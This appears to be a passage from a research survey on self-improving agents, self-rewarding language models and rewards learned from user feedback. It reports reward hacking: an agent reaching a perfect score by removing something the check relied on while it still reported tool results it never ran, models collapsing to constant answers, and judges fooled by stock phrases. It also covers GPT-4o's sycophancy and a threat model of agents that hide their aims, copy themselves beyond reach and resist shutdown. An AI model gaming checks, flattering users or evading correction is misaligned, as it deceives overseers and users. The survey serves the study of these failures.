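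In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same system to look for a fix for another problem: the language model sometimes reported results from tools it had never run. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 with an automatic check on three tasks. After 150 rounds, one agent had reached 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it did so by removing something the check relied on, against its instructions, and the false reports continued.

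The scoring formula never changed, but the check used material that the agent's own code produced, so the agent could alter the check's input, as with the fake diamonds on the lens. The agent couldn't see the evaluation code, so it is uncertain whether the edit was aimed at the check. Either way, the high score made the agent look successful. Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of failure more often when agents could read the evaluation code, so hiding it did help.

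### More search towards the wrong target

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how promising a whole family of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task. Both changes make the search more effective, so it also finds the faults in a test sooner.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites the perfect score of the Darwin Gödel Machine's descendant and models the general problem mathematically. In the model, each member of a population chooses one of two actions, and only those that chose the successful one reproduce. The population grows fastest if its members choose each action as often as that action succeeds. Suppose the first action now succeeds 60 percent of the time, but the agents have been choosing it 40 percent of the time. In each generation,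 an agent produces several variants of itself, an evaluator keeps the one closest to a target, and learning closes part of the gap between that variant and the target.

The agent approaches the evaluator's target just as fast when that target is wrong, and more variants speed it up. With a target of 70 percent and learning that closes a tenth of the gap each time, the agent passes the correct 60 percent in the eleventh generation and continues toward 70. With one variant per generation, each able to close up to half of the gap, it typically passes 60 percent by the third. It ends with about a quarter of its original loss, so even this faulty evaluator is useful. With a target of 90 percent, it would end with nearly four times its original loss.

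In the model, reproduction provides a second check on behaviour that doesn't depend on the evaluator. A group that already behaves correctly will eventually outgrow the others, but slowly if the error is small. With a target of 70 percent, a correct group that starts as one in 10,000 of the population needs roughly 400 generations to reach half. An engineered system has no such check unless somebody builds one.

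### Old scores and inherited faults

A test that is right when the system applies it can also become wrong later. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to repeatedly edit programs to make them more efficient. The programs had to check permissions before acting. One natural optimisation is to remember that a user has permission and check again only when the user's access token changes. This passed every test. The researchers then added a rule that let someone else withdraw the permission without changing the token. The original program, which checked every time, remained correct, but many of the optimised ones now acted without permission.

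To see whether a self-improving system would recover, they combined these tasks with the Darwin Gödel Machine's procedures for choosing parents and updating the archive. In 48 runs, they compared a system that kept using the scores already in its archive with one that retested the stored programs. The table shows the selected programs after 60 edits.

| Scores used | Unsafe, original tests | Fully correct, original tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
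|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| Refreshed | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |

In all 22 unsafe runs, the archive already contained a correct program, but the system chose an unsafe one because it had earned a better score under the old rule. All 22 runs used the same editing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so other editors might produce a different rate. The failures that remained on independent tests show that refreshing a score can't make up for situations the tests leave out.

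The results also depended on which program was tested. In a related experiment, checking only the programs chosen for further editing left every unsafe program in use, whereas checking the program about to run removed them all on the original tests. A faulty program could stay in use even after the fault was found, because under a common rule the system keeps its current program if all the proposed replacements fail, even when the current program has failed too. Going back to the original program in such cases restored safety every time, because that program was still correct. If no stored program passes, Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend pausing until one does. These precautions still allowed useful self-improvement. In their main study, two of the safest strategies cut running costs by more than 43 percent, not counting the cost of the tests.

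An agent can keep faults it learned from a test after the test is replaced. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system that can edit its own procedure for improving itself. Some benchmark tasks used websites whose security certificates no outside authority had confirmed, so the system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark. Pu and colleagues add that if a system can also revise its evaluation criteria, a higher score may mean only that the system now measures something else. They find that studies of reused improvement procedures have focused more on gains in ability than on whether safety requirements survive and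 people can still intervene.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that a self-modifying agent can become less responsive to correction in a way that no test of its present behaviour would detect. They imagine an agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and that gradually edits its update rule to give the corrections less weight. It still performs well and may even improve, but each correction changes it less. Unlike the realistic agent of 2016, it doesn't need to foresee a correction and resist it. A small synthetic study illustrates the mechanism, but Wang and colleagues do not claim to have observed it in a deployed system. They propose, among other checks, giving the agent a batch of corrections after it has modified itself and measuring how much they still change it.

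## Language models that supply their own reward

When a language model grades its own answers, the same weights produce both the answers and the grades, so every training update changes both. The model can change how it is graded without tampering with a test, as some of the code-rewriting agents did. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that two large commercial models were trained with self-grading. DeepSeek-V4 acted as its own judge, and Kimi K2 learned partly from critiques of its own work. Neither developer reported whether the judge's confidence matched how often it was right. Most published experiments on drift use much smaller models.

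### One model as writer and judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues introduced the method. In the first round, they trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 example answers written by people and 1,630 examples of graded answers, keeping only grades that ranked answers in the same order as people had.

1. A separate model, which never changed, wrote new prompts.
2. The current model wrote four answers to each prompt.
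3. The same model graded every answer from 0 to 5, three times over, following written instructions that gave points for qualities such as relevance and usefulness.
4. Training made the answer with the highest average grade more likely relative to the one with the lowest. The algorithm was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer.
5. The resulting model became the writer and the judge for the next round.

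The judge's weights changed only between rounds. The grading instructions, the human examples and the prompt-writing model stayed fixed throughout. An outside model, Claude 2, compared saved versions on 253 prompts to determine when each round should stop.

| Model | Agreement with human rankings | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Answer length (first model = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grading examples | 65.1% | – | – |
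| First | 78.7% | 9.9% | 1.0 |
| Second | 80.4% | 15.4% | 1.4 |
| Third | 81.7% | 20.4% | 2.3 |

Self-reward improved the judge without new human rankings, but most of the judge's improvement came from the original rankings. The grading examples added 13.6 points of agreement, and two rounds of self-reward added 3. The fixed instructions mattered even more. With a different set, the model in the top row agreed with people on only 26.6 percent of pairs.

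It is hard to tell whether the answers drifted. The wins in the table are based on GPT-4's judgments, and model judges tend to score long answers higher. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later models more often. Over the same two rounds, however, scores fell from 60.3 to 57.7 percent on a set of school mathematics problems and from 57.5 to 53.1 percent on a set of science questions. Yuan and colleagues ran only three models in one setting and left open whether reward hacking could occur.

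A later method, Meta-Rewarding, has the model grade its own grades as well. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that a judge that stops improving limits the quality of the feedback and makes reward hacking more likely, so Meta-Rewarding trains the judge directly alongside the writer. It also counteracts the preference for long answers. But the same weights produce the grades and evaluate them, so a mistake the model makes at both levels goes uncorrected.

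### When good and bad answers converge

Self-rewarding training can also lose its learning signal when the chosen and rejected answers become too similar in quality. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B for four rounds and had GPT-4o mini, which took no part in the training, score the chosen and rejected answers. The gap between their scores shrank ninefold. As the model improved, its worst answers improved too, and its answers became less varied.

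DPO needs that gap. For a chosen answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, its update is proportional to

(1 − σ(r̂)) × (∂log π(y₊)/∂θ − ∂log π(y₋)/∂θ)

where π is the model's probability for an answer, θ stands for its weights, and σ(r̂) is a number between 0 and 1 that grows as the model learns to prefer y₊. Wang and colleagues prove that the second bracket shrinks towards zero as the model's internal representations of the two answers converge. The model then stops learning, whether or not its judge is any good.

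Their remedy also uses answers from an earlier and a later version of the model. The starting model answers every prompt, and its worst answer becomes the rejected one if it scores below the current model's worst. They also train a temporary next version, whose best answer becomes the chosen one if it scores above the current model's best. On a standard test of instruction following, the resulting model won 29.4 percent of comparisons, against 19.7 percent for ordinary self-rewarding with the same amount of computation.

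The fixed part is a model that supplies poor answers for comparison. This keeps the learning signal from fading, but the current model still does all the grading during training, so nothing prevents a strong signal from training it toward the wrong objective.

### Rewarding agreement

A model can also produce a reward by majority vote, without grading anything. It answers the same question many times, and each answer earns 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. This works at first because a model's most common answer is right more often than a typical single answer. The voting rule and the questions stay fixed, but the most common answer can change with every update to the model.

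Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues tried this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), using a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters and taking 32 answers to each problem. On two of three training sets, the model at its peak did about as well as one trained with the correct answers. On the third, which had 17,398 harder problems, accuracy on separate tests rose for about 400 to 600 steps, then fell sharply as the reward jumped. The model had begun to respond to every question with nearly random text followed by the same final answer. Training for longer on one of the easier sets led to a similar collapse.

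A model rewarded for agreement among its own answers can maximize its reward by always giving the same answer. An example in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows that this collapse may have little to do with ability. After 846 steps of agreement training, a model with 3 billion parameters correctly worked out that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also found the right formula for the top speed of a wheel but answered 0, and both answers earned the full reward.

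### Why the first majority wins

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse this process for a single question. Write pᵢ for the share of the model's samples that give answer i. In a slightly simpler version of the reward, a sample earns the chance that another sample agrees with it, which is pᵢ. The average reward is then Σpⱼ², and in one form of their model each share changes at the rate

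dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(pᵢ − Σpⱼ²)

An answer becomes more likely if its share is larger than the average reward, and less likely if its share is smaller. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 50 percent of the time, the right answer 40 percent of the time and a third answer 10 percent of the time. The average reward is 0.42, so the right answer becomes less likely from the first update. The table shows three large updates, with a step size of 5 chosen for illustration.

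| Updates | Wrong answer | Right answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

If half the initial samples had contained the right answer, the same updates would have made the model almost always right. In both cases, training makes the model almost always give the answer that was most common at the start. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result for majority voting.

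A common countermeasure is a bonus for rare answers, which keeps the language model exploring. Hwang and Hwang show that, in their model, such a bonus can keep the right answer among the samples but can't correct a wrong majority, because it treats all answers alike and so doesn't change their order.

They tested this on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half. After 200 steps without a bonus, the model had collapsed onto one answer for 66 to 79 percent of the problems they tracked. With a bonus slightly stronger than the predicted minimum, this happened for at most 2 percent.

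| | Before training | Agreement only | Agreement and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| Right answer somewhere among 32 | – | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Accuracy when a separate verifier picks from 32 | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

Agreement training improved single answers because they came to match the majority answer, but the majority answer became no more accurate. The last row suggests that someone with this fixed verifier would have done better on these problems by skipping agreement training.

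*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rise and fall for rewards based on agreement and rewards based on the model's confidence. When the collapse came depended more on the starting model than on the engineering. Small sets of problems are an exception. On a test of 30 problems, the model trained by Shafayat and colleagues kept its accuracy even after its samples came to agree on an answer for nearly every problem. Once all the samples for each problem agree, they earn the same reward, so training no longer changes the model. With thousands of fresh problems, training keeps pushing the model toward agreement until the easiest solution is to give every problem the same answer.

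*Co-rewarding* (2025) rewards agreement across rephrased versions of a question. On three models, voting accuracy stayed stable with this method but declined with plain voting. A model that answered 0 to everything would still earn the maximum reward, so rephrasing probably makes this collapse harder to reach without lowering its reward.

### A judge that learned to accept wrong answers

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) based the reward on a model's answer to a question instead of on a vote. A 4-billion-parameter model solved school mathematics problems, then read each solution together with the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". The wording of the question stayed fixed, but the judge changed with every update because it used the model's latest weights.

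Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, almost as fast as when the reward was based on the correct answers. When training ran much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions were now full of stock phrases, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and repetitions of the final answer. The judge accepted them even when the answer was wrong.

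The experiments don't support blaming the changing judge for the collapse. In the shorter runs, a frozen copy of the starting model worked about as well as the changing one. With two other frozen judges, accuracy peaked and then declined, much as Gao and colleagues found with frozen reward models. Adding three frozen judges to the changing one and averaging their rewards made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found phrases that scored well with most of the judges.

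### Small amounts of fixed information

Showing the judge the correct answer on some prompts did prevent the collapse. With answers for 10 percent of the prompts, accuracy stayed stable through the long run, and with 1 percent it slipped only slightly. The judge still produced the reward, but on these prompts it could compare the solution with an answer that training didn't change.

The logarithm is one likely reason that 1 percent is enough, even though the other 99 percent still reward the stock phrases. Suppose a correct solution always gets a probability of 0.98. A wrong one with stock phrases gets 0.99 when the judge works alone and 0.01 when the judge sees the right answer.

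| | Logarithm as reward | Plain probability as reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the phrases on an ordinary prompt | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Loss on a prompt with a known answer | 4.6 | 0.97 |
| Average gain, 99% of prompts | 0.010 | 0.0099 |
| Average loss, 1% of prompts | 0.046 | 0.0097 |

With the logarithm, the rare loss outweighs the frequent gain by more than four to one, whereas the two would nearly cancel with plain probabilities. The calculation also assumes that the model can't tell which prompts have known answers and that it uses the same phrases on all of them. The known answers would not protect against a trick that worked only on a type of problem missing from the known 1 percent.

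Shafayat and colleagues used a similar amount of information to decide when to stop training. They set aside 1 percent of their training problems, with correct answers, and stopped when accuracy on these peaked. At that point the model was also close to its best on all the other tests. Stopping early avoids the collapse but leaves the reward as exploitable as before.

They also tried replacing the changing vote with a frozen one. The untrained model voted once on every problem, and training used those stored answers throughout. Performance was about as good as with the changing vote and stayed stable. A frozen vote is harder to exploit than a frozen judge, because a stored answer stays the same whatever the model writes, while a judge scores new text each time and may wrongly reward some of it. However, the original vote's mistakes stay in the reward.

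*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also writes its own problems. One copy of a model earns reward for problems that a second copy solves about half the time, and the second learns from majority votes. The researchers added 1 to 5 percent of a data set of 232,000 human-labelled examples. The first copy used a few of them as patterns for new problems, and the second trained on them directly.

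| Average over nine tests | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Self-made problems only | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| With 1% of the human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| With 5% of the human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| A model trained on the full data set | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The human examples gave modest gains and delayed the point where improvement stopped. They fixed what counted as a correct answer and also kept the self-made problems close to subjects that people had chosen. One percent here is still about 2,300 examples.

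### A judge that stayed accurate

Agnihotri and Kapoor took a more conservative approach and kept the whole judge fixed. Theirs is a separate model of 26 billion parameters, about 15 times the size of the model it trained, so the smaller model did not supply its own reward. The judge reads a solution and gives the probability that the final answer is correct. Before training began, the researchers adjusted this probability p with

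r = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p) and σ reverses that transformation. They chose a and b to fit 1,024 labelled answers from other models. The aim was calibration, meaning that about 80 percent of the answers with a reward of 0.8 should be correct.

They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and recorded the true accuracy of every answer without using it for the reward.

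| Reward | Score on 500 test problems | Average reward minus true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | −0.04 to −0.06 |
| Correct answers | 76.9% | – |

The calibrated judge's average reward stayed slightly below the true accuracy throughout. If the model had learned to fool the judge, the reward would have risen above the accuracy. The model also learned about as much from the judge as it did from the correct answers.

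The two fitted numbers explain only part of the calibrated judge's accuracy. The ordinary judge used the same underlying language model and the same kind of fit, but it was about twice as far from the truth. The calibrated judge also had extra training in making decisions. When *a* is above zero, the fit never changes which of two answers scores higher, so an answer that fools the judge still beats an honest one. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the calibrated judge. They trained only one model with each reward, so the 1.3-point lead over the ordinary judge may be chance.

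The run was also short, at 100 steps and 25,600 answers. Shafayat and colleagues trained their model on about 200,000 answers before its accuracy began to fall. The models and rewards differ too much for a direct comparison, but the short run doesn't rule out a later collapse.

The judge became overconfident on problems that the model mostly failed. It gave answers an average 28 percent chance of being correct, but only 17 percent were. Its two fitted numbers had come from answers of mixed difficulty and did not carry over to this harder set. The researchers recommend refitting them on about a hundred labelled hard answers. The model still improved to 74.1 percent, compared with 75.3 percent when it trained on the same problems with the correct answers.

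### How this differs from an outer objective

The Atari agents of Xu and colleagues used a fixed return to score every change to their learned return. In the language-model experiments, a model that trains on its own grades also changes how it grades, as a side effect of learning to answer, but no step of the algorithm measures whether the new grading would train a better model than the old grading.

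Rentschler and Roberts use known answers directly in the inner objective. These answers correct the reward on their own prompts and affect the other prompts only through the shared weights. The 1 percent that Shafayat and colleagues set aside comes closer to an outer objective, because it measures the result of training on problems the model hasn't trained on, but they use it only to decide when to stop training.

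A designer could build a full outer objective from the same labelled problems. After each update, an algorithm would measure accuracy on them and adjust the judge to raise it. This would optimize much harder against a small set of problems. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that when developers tuned a judge on ten cases, it came to fit those ten rather than human judgement in general. In the same project, the system under training learned on its own to copy wording that the judge rewarded, instead of becoming more precise. A few known answers may work well partly because the algorithm relies on them so little.

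### Why the evidence comes mostly from mathematics

In every clear collapse described here, the reward rose while accuracy fell. Measuring accuracy requires known answers, which are easy to get in mathematics. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, which is easy with numbers and hard with essays. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is still unclear when training without labels works, even for reasoning tasks. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a model trained from a few easy labelled problems and lists creative writing and scientific research among the tasks still to try.

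The lack of reported collapses in open-ended work is weak evidence that self-reward is safe there. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, the trained model's answers grew longer and won more comparisons, but another language model did most of the judging and may have shared the trained model's bias toward longer answers.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict what a computer will display after a command or a click. A language model judge grades each prediction, and for some of the data a program also checks whether the prediction is right. The Qwen team gave the judge's score 90 percent of the weight and the program's check 10 percent. During training, the model had learned to add praise to its predictions, such as saying that an operation had completed successfully with every field filled in correctly. These remarks don't affect the program's check. The team also told the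 judge to grade predictable content by exact match and hid the model's reasoning from it, so the effect of the program's check alone is unclear.

For tasks that no program can check, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing a judge's current scores sₜ with the scores s₀ that the original judge gives the same answers:

drift = 1 − corr(sₜ, s₀)

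This measure needs no correct answers, but like the gap between γ and γ′, it tracks change rather than error, so it would count even the improvement in Yuan and colleagues' judge as drift. To tell improvement from decline, a designer still needs human judgements unaffected by training. The survey recommends anchoring scores to these or to a strong, fixed judge, and notes that nobody has yet validated the measure in experiments.

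## Rewards adapted to what users say they like

Users constantly react to what AI systems produce, including advice and conversation that no program can grade. In April 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed using these reactions to adjust an agent's reward. Silver had co-written the 2018 Atari work, which borrowed Sutton's check on the next example. Also in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that it had trained partly on user reactions.

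### A reward with two levels

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, object to training language models on human ratings. A rater judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, so the agent can't discover a strategy that the rater underrates. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of the agent's actions. For a cake recipe, a user's report of how the cake tasted is a grounded reward, but an expert's approval of the written recipe is not. Heart rates, exam results and carbon dioxide levels are grounded too.

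No single signal suits an assistant whose users want different things. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a reward. For a user learning Spanish, the reward might be exam results. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine several signals, in the simplest case as a weighted sum:

r_η = η₁ × (heart-rate score) + η₂ × (hours slept) + η₃ × (steps taken)

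At the lower level, the agent learns to maximise r_η. At the upper level, training adjusts η to raise the satisfaction the user reports. If a heavy weight on steps leads the agent to recommend so much walking that the user's knees hurt, reported satisfaction drops and training should lower η₃. The measured signals arrive constantly and the user's reports only occasionally, so a little human data could guide a lot of learning.

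User satisfaction is the outer objective here. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton describe it as the agent's overall objective and r_η as an intrinsic reward that serves it. Satisfaction plays the same role as the number of worms eaten in the experiments of Sorg and colleagues.

Silver and Sutton consider this arrangement a safety benefit because trial and error can often correct a misaligned reward gradually. If an agent were maximising paper clips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They write that people similarly set goals for each other and revise a goal when they notice someone gaming it. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods.

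The chapter contains no algorithm or experiment for the two levels. The correction works only if the user notices the harm and reports it, the reward changes, and the agent learns from the new reward, all before the harm becomes irreversible.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on reinforcement learning agents of this kind, agrees that they are a likely route to very powerful AI. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that nobody knows how to write a reward that would make such an agent care about its users, and that adjusting the reward by feedback doesn't help.

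The argument starts with the measured signals, which an agent could raise in ways the designer did not intend. It could raise a step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, hours of sleep by drugging the user, and a Spanish exam result by bribing the examiner. A sufficiently capable agent could do best on fitness by forcing the user to exercise and stopping anyone from switching the agent off.

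Silver suggested in a podcast that an agent could respond to people's signals of distress and happiness, though he said an enormous amount of research was still needed. Byrnes replies that an agent could exploit this feedback too, by forcing people to give good ratings or by changing people so that they show less distress.

The upper level of the proposal is supposed to catch such problems. Byrnes pictures it as an algorithm that sets 100 weights on 100 measured inputs, guided by a user who presses a "good" or "bad" button. He calls the set of possible weight combinations a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every combination would make a very capable agent dangerous, no method of choosing among them can make it safe.

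Developers already fix their agents by trial and error. They train one, watch it, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time. It stops working when an agent plans well enough to see correction as an obstacle and plan around it, just as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. Such an agent would hide its aim and copy itself somewhere its developers couldn't reach. Less capable agents might try this first and fail, but Byrnes thinks developers would train away the visible misbehaviour and believe they had solved the problem.

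A correct reward would not be enough either, because an agent that plans ahead compares its plans using its critic's predictions of reward. The critic is reliable in familiar situations, but an inventive plan leads to unfamiliar ones. The reward normally corrects the critic only after the agent acts, which is too late if the agent has already escaped or rewritten the reward. As examples of the critic and the reward disagreeing, Byrnes notes that many people refuse an addictive drug that their brain's reward system would score very highly, and some addicts take medicine that blocks the reward.

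Byrnes also explains why he expects such an agent to be indifferent to people by default. Most humans have innate social drives that make kindness rewarding in itself, and language models pick up human habits from the text they learn to imitate. An agent that learns only from its own experience has neither these drives nor these habits, so it would cooperate only as long as cooperating benefited it.

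Shortening the agent's time horizon might help. An agent rewarded for the user's fitness over the next hour has little reason to seize power, but it can't make the long-term plans that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes notes that Silver and Sutton see an advantage in effective strategies that people can't understand, while a group at Google DeepMind working on a safety method called MONA considers them dangerous. Byrnes thinks that a safe reward probably exists, and hopes to find one by studying how the human brain produces its social drives.

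### Where the two sides differ

Sutton replied on X, and Byrnes answered him there. Byrnes also quotes a talk in which Sutton asked why people expect the worst of AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes responds that the chapter predicts what future agents will do by reasoning about their algorithms, so others may reason about those agents' motives in the same way.

A reader of the essay raised a different objection, that developers may have to solve the problem before they can build anything very capable, because an agent that games its reward produces papers that look good and code that doesn't work. Byrnes answered that a much cruder method would be enough to make agents useful. The owner keeps a reward button and presses it only when the result is beyond doubt, such as when the money is in the bank. This would work until the agent could take control of the button. He added that it wouldn't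 work for alignment research, because people can be convinced by bad arguments and never find out.

Byrnes claims that every combination of signals is dangerous, but he supports this with examples rather than a proof, and the claim applies only to agents able to overpower or deceive their users. He accepts that correction works for weaker agents, so the disagreement is about what happens as agents improve. Silver and Sutton's paper-clip example depends on a user's feedback still restraining an agent that could control the user, but they give no reason why it would.

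Both men have since started companies. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Silver had left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. By September it was valued at $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). The new cofounders include Junhyuk Oh, who led the work on learned update rules, and Alexandre Laterre, one of the three researchers who described the leak between the inner and outer objectives. Sutton left Keen in July to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

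In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, who invested in Silver's company, say it wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own experience, with no pre-training. Another backer, Mhatre, suggests in *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* that this could make the system easier to align, because it depends less on learning from human behaviour. Byrnes argues that it makes alignment harder, because an agent that never imitates people won't pick up their consideration for others, even though it also avoids their bad habits.

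### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's experience in 2025 with a far less capable system shows how user feedback can go wrong without any scheming. On April 24 and 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the language model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* adds that it endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

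OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models. During training, several reward signals score the model's answers on such things as whether they are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. OpenAI's staff choose the signals and their relative weights.

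The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs data probably contributed, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The assessment does not include the weights of the reward signals.

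A made-up example shows how individually harmless changes can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer at 0.80 and a flattering one at 0.70, while users' ratings score them at 0.60 and 0.90. Three separate changes each move a tenth of the total weight from the primary signal to signals that behave like the ratings.

| Changes made | Weight moved | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
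|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Training still favours the candid answer after any one or two of the changes, but favours flattery when all three are made. Testing each change separately would not reveal this.

### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI checked the combined model in several ways before release.

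| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | generally good |
| A/B test, comparing versions on a small share of users | thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | how the model felt to talk to | some said it felt slightly off |

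The company also ran safety evaluations, but the ones that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and research on related matters such as emotional reliance was under way but not yet part of the release process. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy either. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

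OpenAI had to weigh good scores against a vague unease, and it launched the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

A fixed set of evaluations can only find the faults that somebody thought to measure. A new model that matches the old one on 50 tests may still be much worse in some way they don't measure. The risk grows when a team also uses the tests to choose among changes, for the same reason that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's video recommender lost diversity and well-being.

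The A/B test had a different weakness, because it counted thumbs ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. Good ratings therefore showed that the training had worked, but gave little independent evidence that the model was better. The users in the test probably liked flattery for the same reasons as the users whose ratings had trained the model.

The timing of the feedback also mattered. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about an answer within moments of reading it. Using such ratings as the outer objective resembles setting γ′ close to 0. For example, a user might give a thumbs-up to encouragement to quit a job, and the rating would not reflect their regret months later.

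### What OpenAI changed

After the release, staff watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday, April 27, they saw that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It would also treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results were good. It would give some updates to volunteers first and explain known limitations in the release notes.

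The new sycophancy tests check for the fault that OpenAI had just found. Giving more authority to testers' impressions protects against a broader range of faults, because testers can object to something nobody has defined yet. But impressions are hard to compare, and some will be wrong. The announced changes cover how OpenAI judges a finished model and don't settle how much weight users' ratings should have in training.

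OpenAI's process resembles Silver and Sutton's two levels, with staff doing the work of the upper level. They adjusted the reward signals, looked at how users responded and reversed the change when it went badly. So the episode supports the claim that people can correct a bad reward by trial and error. But an algorithm that adjusted the reward only to raise users' ratings, as measured in the A/B test, would probably have kept the update. The people who reversed it looked at more than the ratings and applied a standard of their own.

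### Other products that train on users' reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a problem similar to OpenAI's. Researchers trained a reward model to predict when users of a chat assistant would leave a "Love" reaction. They compared three versions of the assistant in live use, each on at least a million prompts. Users left more Love reactions as training gave more weight to the predicted reactions, but the version with the most weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily.

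The developers of another chat system may have found the reason. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), they report that users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when "thank you" and "good night" are common. A model of these reactions learns to value farewells and flattery. The team found further biases:

- Users often skip the button when the assistant asks a clarifying question and press it after the final answer, so the reward model favours long answers over questions.
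- Some activities, such as romantic role-play or making images, have a different share of positive ratings from others, so the reward model can score the type of activity instead of the quality of the answer.
- The reward model pays too much attention to how pleased the user already was before the latest answer.

The predicted reactions had agreed well with the team's ordinary reward model in a small study, but the team stopped using them as a direct training reward after an experiment failed. It now uses them only as additional scores for ranking sampled answers, which exploits their errors less than training on them directly would.

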